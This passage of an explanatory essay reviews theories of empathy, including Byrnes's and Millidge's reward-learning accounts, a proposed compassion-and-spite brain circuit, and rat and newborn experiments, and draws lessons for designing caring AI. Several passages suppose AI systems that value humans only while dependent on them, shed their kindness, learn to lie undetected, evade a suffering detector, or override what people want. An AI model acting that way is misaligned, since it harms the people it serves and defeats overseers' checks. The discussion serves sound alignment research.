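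Byrnes then compares eating tofu with watching a friend, Ahmed, eat it. Only the eater chews, tastes the tofu and ends up full. A world model that predicts events well must represent this difference, and the reward model can then use it. Only eating brings reward, so false predictions of reward correct the model, as they did for the robot arm. The same reasoning applies to being comfortable and to being happy. Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but doubts that the effect would last five minutes.

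Byrnes accepts that the representations continue to overlap. Some of the same neurons presumably represent tofu whoever is eating it, and he thinks evolution may have built social instincts out of such overlaps. He objects only that an overlap does not provide a lasting motive by itself. Both men therefore expect to find shared representations, like those in the Bath project, in a brain or an artificial network.

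In a discussion under his essay, *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, Byrnes argues that the discomfort of simulating someone else's pain would not give a person enough reason to help. He says people notice why an analogy feels good or bad. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu can expect to enjoy it with feta too, but if they only like the taste of tofu, the similar feel gives them no reason to expect to like feta. Similarly, being punched is bad because it hurts, and seeing Ahmed punched does not hurt, so a person with no other concern for Ahmed might briefly think of their own pain and then carry on. Byrnes adds that people have submitted to torture out of empathy, which a moment's discomfort is much too weak to explain.

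Another participant remarked that people sometimes avoid the discomfort by not thinking about what the other person feels. This has almost no downside for them when the other person has no power over them, which is worrying if the simulator is a powerful machine.

### The dispute in numbers

Suppose an agent predicts its reward from two facts, whether someone is comfortable and whether that someone is the agent itself:

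predicted reward = *w*_e × (event) + *w*_s × (it happens to me)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The agent therefore predicts a reward of *w*_e + *w*_s for its own comfort and *w*_e alone for another's. The reward function returns 1 for the agent's own comfort and 0 for anyone else's. After each experience, the agent updates the weights it used by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.2.

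At first the agent experiences only its own comfort. Both weights start at zero, so the first error is 1 and each weight rises to 0.2. The second prediction is 0.4, the error is 0.6, and each weight rises to 0.32. Both weights approach 0.5, where the prediction is correct and learning stops. Through what Millidge calls spillover, the agent now values another's comfort at 0.5, although another's comfort has never brought it any reward.

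Given the experiences so far, weights of 0 and 1 would predict the agent's own comfort as well as an even split does. So would weights of 1 and 0, which would make the agent value everyone's comfort as much as its own. The split is even because the two weights start equal and change by equal amounts. If the world model marked the self with a 2 instead of a 1, the spillover would be 0.2, and with a marker of 0.5 it would be 0.8. The general formula is 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the size of the marker, so the less sharply an agent distinguishes itself from others, the more it initially values what happens to them.

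Then the agent begins to see others in comfort too. The first time, it predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 0, so *w*_e falls to 0.4. When it is next comfortable itself, it predicts 0.9 and receives 1, so both weights rise by 0.02. The table shows how the weights change as the two kinds of experience alternate.

| Experiences of each kind | Predicted reward for another's comfort | Predicted reward for its own comfort |
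|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The weights approach *w*_e = 0 and *w*_s = 1, the only pair that predicts both kinds of experience correctly, so Byrnes is right about where the learning ends. The time this takes depends on the learning rate and on how often the agent observes others. In this example, a third of the spillover remains after ten observations.

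Adding pain to the example at first supports Millidge's argument. Suppose the agent's own pain brings a reward of −1 and another's pain brings 0. The self marker now has to add 1 for comfort and subtract 1 for pain, which a single weight cannot do. If the agent meets all four situations equally often, the weights with the smallest squared error are 0 for the marker, 0.5 for anyone's comfort and −0.5 for anyone's pain, so spillover persists however long the agent trains.

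But this agent also keeps undervaluing its own comfort by half. A reward model that could represent "comfort, and mine" as a single feature would correct both errors at once, and an ordinary neural network can learn such combinations. This takes one extra feature for each kind of event that brings reward, which is far less than duplicating every concept in the world model. Millidge's point about storage therefore gives little reason to expect the spillover to last, and he acknowledges that larger reward models may draw finer distinctions.

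### How concern could last

When the agent sees another in comfort, the weight on the event changes by

Δ*w*_e = *α*(*r* − *w*_e)

where *α* is the learning rate and *r* is the reward that the agent receives on that occasion. The spillover vanishes if *r* is zero, *α* is above zero, and the reward model can tell the agent's own comfort from another's. Concern can last if any of these conditions fails.

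If another's comfort brings a real reward of 0.3, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7 and stay there for as long as the reward continues. Millidge also relies on a real reward in his reply to Byrnes, who had asked in the comments on Millidge's post about an agent whose only reward is eating chocolate. Whenever this agent sees someone else eat chocolate, it predicts a reward that never comes, so it should learn to stop predicting one. Millidge replied that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience. Where they keep it, he suggested, the brain may pass the prediction error to another region, which determines whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issues an actual reward or punishment.

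Such a region could produce both shared happiness and pleasure at an enemy's pain, which a single weight cannot. It would also be a built-in response to how others fare, much like the sympathy reward that Byrnes proposes. With this answer, Millidge therefore defends the idea that spillover is a raw material for concern, but largely gives up the idea that lasting concern comes by default. Byrnes asked how the region would distinguish a friend from an enemy, which Millidge had only sketched.

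The learning rate could instead fall to zero whenever the agent thinks about someone else. Byrnes preferred this explanation in 2023. He proposed that the brain detects when a thought is an empathetic simulation and sends no error signal, though he did not know how it would detect this. In the example, *w*_e would stay at 0.5. However, without correction the agent would also keep its mistakes about what is good for others. The robot arm, whose own good state is a cool gripper, would keep valuing cool hands in people, including people with frostbite.

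A learning rate that is low but above zero may explain why people keep some reflexes. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take a punch to the stomach. He reasons that being hit is much worse than tensing one's stomach unnecessarily. If a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow 2 per cent of the time, tensing is worthwhile as long as the blow is more than fifty times as bad as the effort. The brain should therefore learn only slowly from false alarms. He also guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide whether to cringe, so it can make much finer distinctions when judging thoughts.

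Millidge similarly separates the reward model, which he thinks supplies the motive to help, from a circuit around the amygdala that predicts bodily reactions. If both are right, an agent could still wince at another's pain after losing the wish to help. One reader of Millidge's post expected this of artificial agents in particular. The reader argued that evolution may leave a harmless flinch in place, but that a learning algorithm should discourage an animal from giving up food to spare another a shock. Rats make this sacrifice in some experiments, which the reader took as a sign of an evolved push towards empathy that an AI would lack.

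Concern for others could also last because the reward model cannot distinguish self from other. Without a marker for self, the model gives everyone's comfort the same weight, which settles at the average reward. That average is 0.5 if half of the comfort is the agent's own, but only 0.1 if nine-tenths of it belongs to others. An agent that spent its time among people would therefore end up caring little about anyone's comfort, including its own.

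*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that the brain's model of others' emotions writes to the "same memory address" from which other circuits read the person's own emotions. Byrnes considered a reward model that could not distinguish self from others, but doubted that the brain could build one, since the world model needs that distinction to act sensibly. Engineers can try to make an artificial system partly blind to the distinction by training it to represent itself and others more similarly.

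A milder version is regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. Byrnes mentioned it but did not know how it would help. In the two-weight example it helps slightly. Adding 0.1 × (*w*_e² + *w*_s²) to the squared error from one experience of each kind leaves *w*_e at about 0.08. Changing the strength of the penalty never leaves *w*_e above 0.2.

### Depending on others

An agent that depended on other people might find their comfort rewarding without any special circuit. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested this for highly social animals whose young cannot look after themselves. A contented parent is more likely to feed the baby, so the baby's reward model would correctly learn to assign value to the parent's contentment.

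Byrnes objected that this concern should end when the dependence does. As a child he was not allowed to drive, and driving would have been dangerous. When he was old enough he started without a second thought, because he had never come to see his own driving as bad in itself. Likewise, if he had valued his parents' happiness only for what it brought him, he would have stopped valuing it once he could support himself. It is also unclear why a child's concern for her parents would extend to strangers, since she does not call every adult "Mom" or "Dad".

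The participant answered that people need not be holding on to an outdated lesson, because being nice to others benefits them in almost every environment and adults continue to predict this correctly. Byrnes considers this the kindness of a flatterer, who will turn on you when the situation changes, and contrasts it with kindness that comes from an innate drive. He rejects a proposed middle case, in which people start being kind out of self-interest and then do so everywhere out of habit, because people who generalised that carelessly would also wear winter coats in the tropics.

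Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, thinks the middle case does occur with morality. In his view, people learn that theft and violence rarely benefit them, and come to regard both as wrong, not just unwise. Byrnes replied that people rarely benefit from wearing shoes that are too small, yet nobody thinks doing so is immoral. He suspects the difference comes from an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral ones, and suggested that people have to learn those habits in moral terms. Even so, he thinks few people will give up much to help distant strangers.

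Barnett's account gives some reason to hope that a habit of kindness could outlast the incentives that produced it, but he was describing people, whose teachers could rely on whatever drives their pupils were born with. An artificial agent might correctly predict that it needs humans for electricity, and value their welfare for that reason. It would lose that reason if it could run the power stations itself, and a capable planner might foresee this. Such concern would not be care even while it lasted, because the agent would not value human welfare for its own sake.

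### Using spillover in an artificial agent

An artificial agent might not feel others' pain by simulating them, even if people do, as *Niceness is unnatural* suggests. It might have no single part that functions as pain does, and it might model humans in a very different format from the one it uses to model itself. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful account. It proposes that simulating other people already brings a weak drive to give them what they want, so an AI that simulated humans well enough to follow their instructions would have most of the mechanism for that drive. The claim about the mechanism is plausible, but Byrnes's objection applies to the remaining step, from simulating a preference to wanting to satisfy it.

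An agent may also adopt a person's desires as its own instead of wanting the person to satisfy them. A reader of Millidge's post pointed out that an agent that models his love of chocolate with its own machinery may come to want chocolate for itself and compete with him for it. An agent that can examine its own motives might also remove a concern for others that prediction errors had not corrected. *Niceness is unnatural* describes a hypothetical AI that notices it is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and resolves the inconsistency by giving up the kindness.

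Millidge agreed in the comments that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He proposes that designers could find this early sign of concern and strengthen it through further training. In the two-weight example, if a designer rewards the agent with 0.3 whenever a human is comfortable, *w*_e will end at 0.3 whether it started at 0.5 or at 0, so the lasting concern comes entirely from the designer's reward. An early spillover could still help, because an agent that already tends to favour human comfort will more often do things that the designer can reward.

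## Sympathy as a built-in reward: Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit

In 2023 Byrnes could not say how a brain would detect that it was simulating another person's feelings. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in November 2024, proposes an answer. He thinks people are born with a circuit that detects when they are thinking about another person, registers how that person seems to feel, and responds with a reward or punishment. The same circuit would produce compassion towards friends and spite towards enemies.

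### Innate circuits and learned concepts

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts life with random connections and acquires everything a person knows. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify, including the reward function. Sympathy seems to need both. On Byrnes's view, the reward has to be innate, because otherwise learning would soon remove concern for others, but its triggers are mostly learned.

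Suppose the student reads in a text message that the woman has burned her hand, and feels sorry for her. A pattern of activity in the student's cortex represents this news. The student's genes cannot specify a connection from that pattern to a circuit for sympathy, because experience determined which neurons represent the woman or the word "burned". If the brain learns the connection instead, its learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when its output is right. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, using the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how a system's internal symbols become connected to things in the world.

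Byrnes's earlier post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses imprinting in geese to illustrate the kind of solution he has in mind. A gosling will follow a suitable object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, nearly always its mother, though it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its signal trains a learned detector to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training stops permanently after the sixteenth hour, and the gosling keeps following what the learned detector recognises. The genes therefore don't have to contain a picture of the mother. Byrnes offers this as a practice exercise and says he has not read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

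The problem arises only if the brain learns its concepts from scratch. If genes supplied a ready-made concept of a person in pain, a much simpler circuit would be enough. Byrnes acknowledges that someone could reject the learning-from-scratch assumption because of this problem, although he does not.

### From a face to a feeling

The circuit begins with innate detectors for human faces, voices, gait and touch. These detectors are crude, like the one that makes people jump at centipedes as well as spiders. Byrnes proposes that any of them can switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that he labels "thinking of a conspecific". He is confident that something of this kind exists, because nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else, for example in mating, fighting and parenting. His best guess at its location is one of the small groups of cells in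 the medial preoptic hypothalamus.

The innate detectors respond only to people who are present. To explain how the student can react to a text message, Byrnes adds what he calls short-term predictors, which learn to predict from activity in the cortex what an innate circuit is about to do. Whenever the innate detectors respond to a person, a predictor strengthens its links with whatever the cortex was representing at that moment. Eventually the thought of a person is enough to trigger the predictor, whose output can switch on the conspecific signal by itself.

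A predictor can also learn the wrong association. Suppose a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider crosses the edge of his vision. If his brain linked his current thought to his alarm, he would learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by first forcing attention onto the spider, so that the man is thinking about it when the learning happens. The brainstem can also control when the predictor learns. In Byrnes's example, it learns only while the man is paying attention to what is in front of him. When he imagines a spider, the predictor still responds, but it does not learn from the spider's absence.

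The remaining step is to register what the other person feels. Normally, the cortex's representation of a feeling has to agree with signals from one's own body, such as a racing heart or a pain in the hand. Byrnes proposes that the conspecific signal briefly withdraws attention from the body. For a fraction of a second, the representation of feeling can settle on whatever best fits the rest of the thought, which is about the other person. If the student is looking at the burned palm, the concept of pain becomes active even though her own hand is fine. A predictor that learned to recognise this concept during her own pains then sends a pain signal to the steering subsystem. Because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat the pain as someone else's.

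This predictor learns only while the student attends to her own body. If it also learned at other times, its response to the woman's pain would fade, as the spillover did in the two-weight example.

Byrnes distinguishes the feelings an observer attributes to someone from the feelings that person causes in the observer. In his example, an employee finds it stressful to talk to Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor learns to predict stress when the employee sees her. Another responds to the concept of stress, so it becomes active when Zoe herself seems stressed. The employee can therefore recognize that Zoe is cheerful while dreading the conversation with her.

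Byrnes calls the brief reading a "transient empathetic simulation", but he concedes that even this name may be too strong. The observer need not take Zoe's perspective, because her own world model only has to link the look on Zoe's face with the concept of stress. Heyes's Learned Matching could explain how people acquire such links. But under Learned Matching, rivalry should weaken or reverse the response to another's distress. In Byrnes's circuit, a rival still registers the distress correctly, and a separate part of the circuit makes it welcome.

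A reading this brief is not yet empathy, because the observer's own state may not resemble the other person's. Byrnes suggests that it does when the predictor's signal is strong and lasts long enough for the observer's body to respond.

### The reward

Byrnes presents the circuit as a diagram. When the conspecific signal is on, a rough formula for its output is

reward = importance × friend-or-enemy sign × the other's seeming pleasure

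and when the signal is off, the output is zero. Seeming pleasure is negative when the other person appears to be suffering. The sign is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, although in Byrnes's version it varies by degrees, from warmth through dislike to an urge to attack at once. Importance is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person. Byrnes thinks the brain measures it by the jump in physiological arousal, such as a quickening pulse, when one notices who it is. He gives the example of a neighbour and a boss whom one likes equally well. People react more strongly to the boss's moods because more depends on them.

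Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's burn puts her seeming pleasure at −8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Her importance to a close friend is 0.9, so the friend's reward is 0.9 × 1 × (−8) = −7.2. A colleague competing with her for a job regards her as an enemy, with an importance of 0.6. His reward is 0.6 × (−1) × (−8) = +4.8, and he enjoys the sight. A visitor wishes her no harm, but nothing in his life depends on her, so her importance to him is only 0.05 and his reward is 0.05 × 1 × (−8) = −0.4.

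Suppose that cold water would raise her seeming pleasure to −2, and that the effort of fetching it subtracts 1 from the helper's reward. Before that subtraction, the friend's reward would rise from −7.2 to −1.8, which more than offsets the effort. The visitor's would rise only from −0.4 to −0.1, so he wouldn't fetch it. The rival's would fall from 4.8 to 1.2, which gives him a reason to keep the water from her.

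These rewards are real, so further learning reinforces the friend's concern, and on Byrnes's account of desire the friend comes to want the woman's relief as an end in itself. This makes the circuit a better candidate for producing care than any mechanism that only matches feelings. However, learning also reinforces the rival's wish to see the woman suffer, and on the same account the rival comes to want her suffering as an end in itself.

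Byrnes leaves mostly open how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that people who bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, become friends by association, and that many other innate circuits probably contribute. This limits the theory's predictions about group bias. It explains how sympathy changes once someone counts as an enemy, but not yet why a person would count members of an arbitrary group as enemies.

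### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the observer wants her to be happy | Approval Reward: the observer wants her to like and admire him |
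| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the observer wants her to suffer | Provocation Reward: the observer wants to pick fights with her |

The same circuit also produces the effects in the right-hand column. When someone makes eye contact, turns to face the observer or says "hey", the observer's conspecific signal activates strongly, and at that moment the other person is almost certainly thinking about him. If she looks pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After many such moments, he comes to want people to be pleased with him, as well as to be happy in general.

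Byrnes uses this to explain why some people seem to care much more about being admired than about others' wellbeing. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly when someone speaks to her. Most of her rewards come when people are thinking about her, so she learns mainly to seek their approval. He proposes the reverse for many autistic people, who may respond readily to people nearby but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He expects people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

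Importance also affects whose approval people want. Byrnes used to think that the more people admire someone, the more they seek that person's approval, but he now thinks the stakes matter more. His nine-year-old works hard to impress his parents, but cared very little about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

People can give themselves a weak dose of Approval Reward by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes identifies this with pride, and in *Reward Function Design* he says it would not surprise him if some people did it 10,000 times a day. He also sketches a parallel circuit that responds to another person's fear or submission and makes people want to dominate others. An engineer who copied all human social instincts into an artificial agent would also copy this drive to dominate.

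### Five ways of not feeling sympathy

Sympathy Reward can fail at any point in the circuit. Byrnes lists five ways it can fail, and the table shows how each would affect the friend's reward of −7.2.

| What the friend does | What changes in the circuit | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about something else | The woman's feelings are no longer an input | 0 |
| Thinks about the woman, but not as a person | The conspecific signal stays off | 0 |
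| Comes to see her as an enemy | The sign changes from +1 to −1 | +7.2 |
| Comes to see her as unimportant | Importance falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Believes that she is fine | Seeming pleasure rises from −8 to −1 | −0.9 |

Byrnes explains dehumanisation as a failure to see someone as a person. An observer may fail to see a woman this way, for example, because he is looking at her deformities instead of her face, or because he thinks of her as a machine without desires of her own.

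Each of these changes makes the friend feel better than fetching cold water would, which leaves her at −1.8. The circuit therefore gives her a motive to help and a stronger motive to stop feeling sympathy. Byrnes thinks people act on this second motive. The easiest way is to look away, which is how he explains compassion fatigue. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer deserved it, doesn't matter or is doing well. In this theory, people learn some of their failures of sympathy because feeling sympathy is unpleasant.

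Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always look away. His main answer is Approval Reward. Compassion is admirable, so people enjoy imagining how their kindness looks to others. He also uses this to explain why helpers often end up feeling better than they did before they knew of the problem. Sympathy Reward alone would only relieve their discomfort. Anxiety can also force people to keep thinking about something they would rather ignore. Love, or a general drive to think about other people and be with them, may also keep their attention on a sufferer.

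Approval Reward is an unreliable safeguard because its effect depends on what a person's friends and idols admire. Byrnes notes that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness. Among people who admire toughness, the same reward would encourage someone to look away from another person's suffering.

The desire for approval may lead people to avoid those who suffer, even among people who value kindness. Byrnes discusses the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, the writer Jai's name for the tendency to blame people who have some contact with a problem and don't solve it completely, even if they made it better. Byrnes explains this tendency by arguing that everyone wants to know who has strong sympathy, since such people make good friends. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, observers learn nothing about her from her failure to help. If she is dealing with Bob,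 they expect her to drop everything, and they count her as an enemy if she stays relaxed and then leaves. She can avoid being judged this way by keeping away from Bob.

### Unwanted effects of sympathy

Sympathy Reward can also respond to things that have no feelings. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. He adds that campaigns for insect welfare would be wasted effort if insects are not sentient, but he takes no position on whether they are. People have little to gain from such mistakes, but Byrnes thinks anxiety can produce them. Someone with a nagging worry that insects are suffering may come up with a story that justifies the worry, whether or not the story is true.

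The reward depends on whether someone seems to feel good, and what makes them feel good may not be what they want. Sympathy alone therefore gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to end a struggle that the friend finds meaningful. Byrnes also cites the historical use of lobotomies. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such acts, because people don't want their friends to resent them. A sympathetic person may also give others what he would like himself, relieve someone's distress now in a way that leaves them worse off later, or help one person at another's expense.

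Sympathy also makes people easier to manipulate. If the friend's reward depends on how the woman seems to feel, the woman can influence the friend by looking miserable, and in the formula a convincing performance has the same effect as real distress.

These problems would be worse in a capable artificial agent with the same reward. It could find ways to make people look happy that no human friend could, and the people around it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their feelings. Its sympathy would be real in the sense that signs of harm would trouble it, but it could still override what people want.

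### How much evidence there is

Byrnes considers the brain's division into learning and steering subsystems "rock-solid", and he is equally sure of the innate detectors and short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the proposals on attention and reading others' feelings. The compassion and spite circuit matters most for whether an agent would care, but he describes it as much more speculative and, at best, oversimplified.

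Byrnes is sure that the brain runs on reinforcement learning, but other researchers dispute this. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls the claim controversial and mentions having argued about it with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh. He attributes much of the controversy to how broadly people define "reinforcement learning". The brain does not use the algorithms in current computer science papers, but animals tend to repeat actions that have turned out well.

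Published criticism of the circuit by neuroscientists is hard to find. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls Byrnes's wider theory "far from validated in its details" but cites several findings that support it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons fire according to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and these signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This shows that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned and can reduce learning in a particular social situation. Byrnes's circuit requires both abilities, but the finding does not show that any animal uses them for sympathy.

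The most detailed objections came from a reader of *Social drives 1*, who offered cases that don't seem to fit the friend-or-enemy sign. A soldier may feel compassion for a wounded enemy, and someone may envy a friend who wins a prize. Byrnes replied that a person can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, as their attention shifts. A speaker might condemn Genghis Khan's massacres in the first half of a sentence and admire his leadership in the second. Byrnes now thinks envy is not a social instinct. A child who sees Sally drinking juice is frustrated because the sight reminds her of juice she can't have, and an empty lunch bag could do the same.

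The reply about envy is plausible, but the one about enemies makes the theory hard to test. If the sign can change from one second to the next, then any reaction to anyone is compatible with the circuit unless someone can measure the sign independently. The reader suggested prompting people to admire and condemn the same person in quick succession while recording their brow and cheek muscles. Byrnes's theory seems to predict that the two expressions would alternate rather than occur together. He answered that a mixed expression might only be very fast alternation, and that experimenters can't know what a participant is thinking. He expected he could explain almost any result, and he acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact.

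Another reader objected in the comments on *Social drives 2* that Approval Reward can keep people enforcing a norm that their friends already value, but something else must have made the friends value it. Sympathy for the victims could explain this where the norm prevents harm, but people also punish harmless offences against fashion. Byrnes responded with a model in which social patterns arise from non-social causes and then sustain themselves. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the common view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural account. Byrnes's circuit is not specialised for rules, so her argument doesn't rule the circuit out, but it does show that an innate basis for following norms is in dispute.

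Byrnes puts more hope in tracing the circuit directly. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that detect faces, follow their connections, and examine each target as a candidate for the conspecific signal. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one is possible within years. But the *Asterisk* essay argues that testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. Until it is tested, the circuit is a detailed hypothesis that fits many everyday observations, most of which Byrnes knew when he designed it.

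### From the brain to artificial agents

The parts of the circuit have changed little since 2024. The abstract of the third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, dated 27 May 2026, lists the same main ingredients and still calls the result a sketch. Byrnes's later work is mostly about what engineers could learn from the circuit. In January 2026 he revised his introductory series on brain-like AI, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* calls it an open problem to choose a reward function that would make such an AI care about people.

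*Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, identifies what Byrnes considers the most important difference between human sympathy and the rewards that engineers normally use. Almost all engineered rewards depend only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Punishing such an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught, so it may learn to lie without getting caught. Sympathy Reward depends on what the person receiving it is thinking. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

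Byrnes has never met these aliens, and they may not have faces. His explanation is that the predictor behind the conspecific signal learns only when people are present, but still responds to thoughts about them when they are absent. For the same reason, most people do not gradually learn to cheat friends who are out of sight.

To copy this, engineers would need a reward function that can detect from an agent's internal representations when the agent is thinking about a person's suffering. They would also have to decide when the detector should learn. If it keeps learning, the agent's motives may fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes, and the agent will exploit those mistakes. If it stops learning, it could lose track of the concepts it was meant to recognise, because, as a reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out, an agent's concepts change as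 it learns. Byrnes doubted that there was a direct solution if the concepts changed a great deal, and he says he has no elegant way to choose between too much learning and too little. Even a detector that kept up would have to recognise humans, and it is uncertain whether it could do so in a machine.

An agent that dislikes thinking about suffering has a motive to think about something else, or to describe the sufferer to itself in terms that the detector doesn't recognise. People have the same motive, and Byrnes believes that Approval Reward does most to restrain it. But in the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in an artificial general intelligence, though he cannot prove that it would fail. If it did fail, an agent with only Sympathy Reward would have the human motive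 to look away without what Byrnes considers the main restraint on it. In his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reports four months of work on applying human social drives to artificial general intelligence, and says that the resulting ideas are in great need of scrutiny.

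## Experiments on animals and people: what produces a shared feeling

Researchers have tested the older theories of empathy more often than Byrnes's circuit. Many of the tests use rats, because an experimenter can control whether a rat has ever felt an electric shock. If rats have to learn to share another's fear, their own experience of shock should matter a great deal. The usual measure is freezing, in which a frightened rat crouches and stops all movement except breathing. A rat that freezes when its neighbour is in pain has probably caught some of the neighbour's fear. But freezing doesn't help the neighbour, so to test whether a shared feeling leads to helping, researchers have to give the animal a way to help.

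### Rats that have felt a shock

Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, trained rats to press a bar for food and then shocked a rat nearby. Any initial slowing soon faded as the rats got used to the other rat's pain. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been receiving shocks for 30 seconds. After this, they pressed far less whenever another rat was in pain. The effect faded gradually but was still present ten days later. Rats that had never been shocked did not show this effect, and rats whose own shocks were unrelated to another rat's pain showed a weaker version.

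The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this rise and slow decline. But Church had trained the observing rat to expect a shock when another rat was in pain, and he could have trained it to fear a buzzer in the same way. The observing rat's fear counts as emotional contagion, but the rat may have been afraid only for itself.

In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011) separated the observer's own experience of shocks from watching another rat receive them. Some female rats received four shocks alone in a box and a fifth the next day, while others spent the same time there without shocks. Each rat later sat in a different box and watched through a perforated screen as a cage-mate received five shocks. Each group had 11 to 15 rats. The previously shocked rats froze, while the others showed no statistically detectable increase in freezing. The previously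 shocked rats froze much less in control sessions, in which the shock device made its usual noises but a plastic floor protected the cage-mate.

Atsak and colleagues suggest that a rat in pain hears its own squeaks and smells the odor it gives off when afraid, and so learns to connect these signs with pain. Heyes cites both experiments in support of Learned Matching.

A simpler explanation, probably partly right, is that shocks make a rat more easily frightened by anything. Even unconnected shocks had some effect on Church's rats. But this doesn't explain why, in *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*, rats with experience of shocks froze when a partner reacted fearfully to a tone but not when the partner stayed calm. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) also report, in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, that a forced swim, which is stressful too, does not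 increase freezing at others' shocks the way earlier shocks do.

It is less clear which signal the rats respond to. Rats in pain give ultrasonic alarm calls, but when Atsak and colleagues played recordings of these calls, rats froze no more than at lower-pitched versions. In a small pilot experiment, the full recording, including audible noises, did make rats freeze, and experienced rats froze more. *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* (Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues, 2023) identifies audible squeaks as one such signal and raises the possibility that rats learn this signal from their own squeaks.

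Other experiments fit Learned Matching less well. Atsak and colleagues mention a study in which mice that had never been shocked froze strongly when another mouse was. They suggest that their own inexperienced rats might have done the same if the shocks had been stronger or more frequent. Such rats would already have some weak associations from handling and other stress. This is plausible, but it makes Learned Matching hard to refute, since every animal hears itself in distress at some point while growing up.

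Prior experience of shock is not always enough to make a rat share another's fear. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, rats that had received shocks themselves froze no more during a partner's shock than on neutral trials. A light had shown them which rat the shock was for, so the partner's pain signaled that the observer was safe. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, such a cue should not become frightening. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but if it is right, a rat shares another's fear only when the other's pain signals that it, too, is in danger.

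Heyes reports that rodents generally respond more to familiar companions, as the perception-action model also predicts. But in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, which used 8 to 15 mice per group, mice that had received shocks froze about equally for cage-mates and strangers. This makes sense if they had learned mainly from their own squeals, which sound like any other mouse's.

Fear can also pass from the observer back to the animal in pain. In the experiment by Atsak and colleagues, shocked rats froze more when the rat watching them froze too. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* (Han, Bruls and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the two rats influence each other. An observer that merely catches the victim's fear may therefore leave the victim worse off.

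### Crying in newborn babies

Newborn babies seem harder for Learned Matching to explain, because they have had little time to learn. In the first three days of life, they cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear equally loud white noise, a computer-generated cry or the cry of an infant chimpanzee. Many researchers take this as evidence that people are born with a tendency to feel what others feel.

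Heyes argues that three days may be long enough for newborns to learn this response, since they cry a good deal and can learn from their own crying. White noise would then have little effect because it sounds unlike their own crying. Both views explain the basic result, so Heyes relies on two details from a 1971 study by the psychologist Marvin Simner. Newborns cried more at the cries of newborns than at those of older babies, which sound different. There was also some evidence that they cried more at recordings of themselves than at recordings of other newborns. Learning from their own crying would explain both findings, while an inherited response to other people's distress has no obvious reason to work this way.

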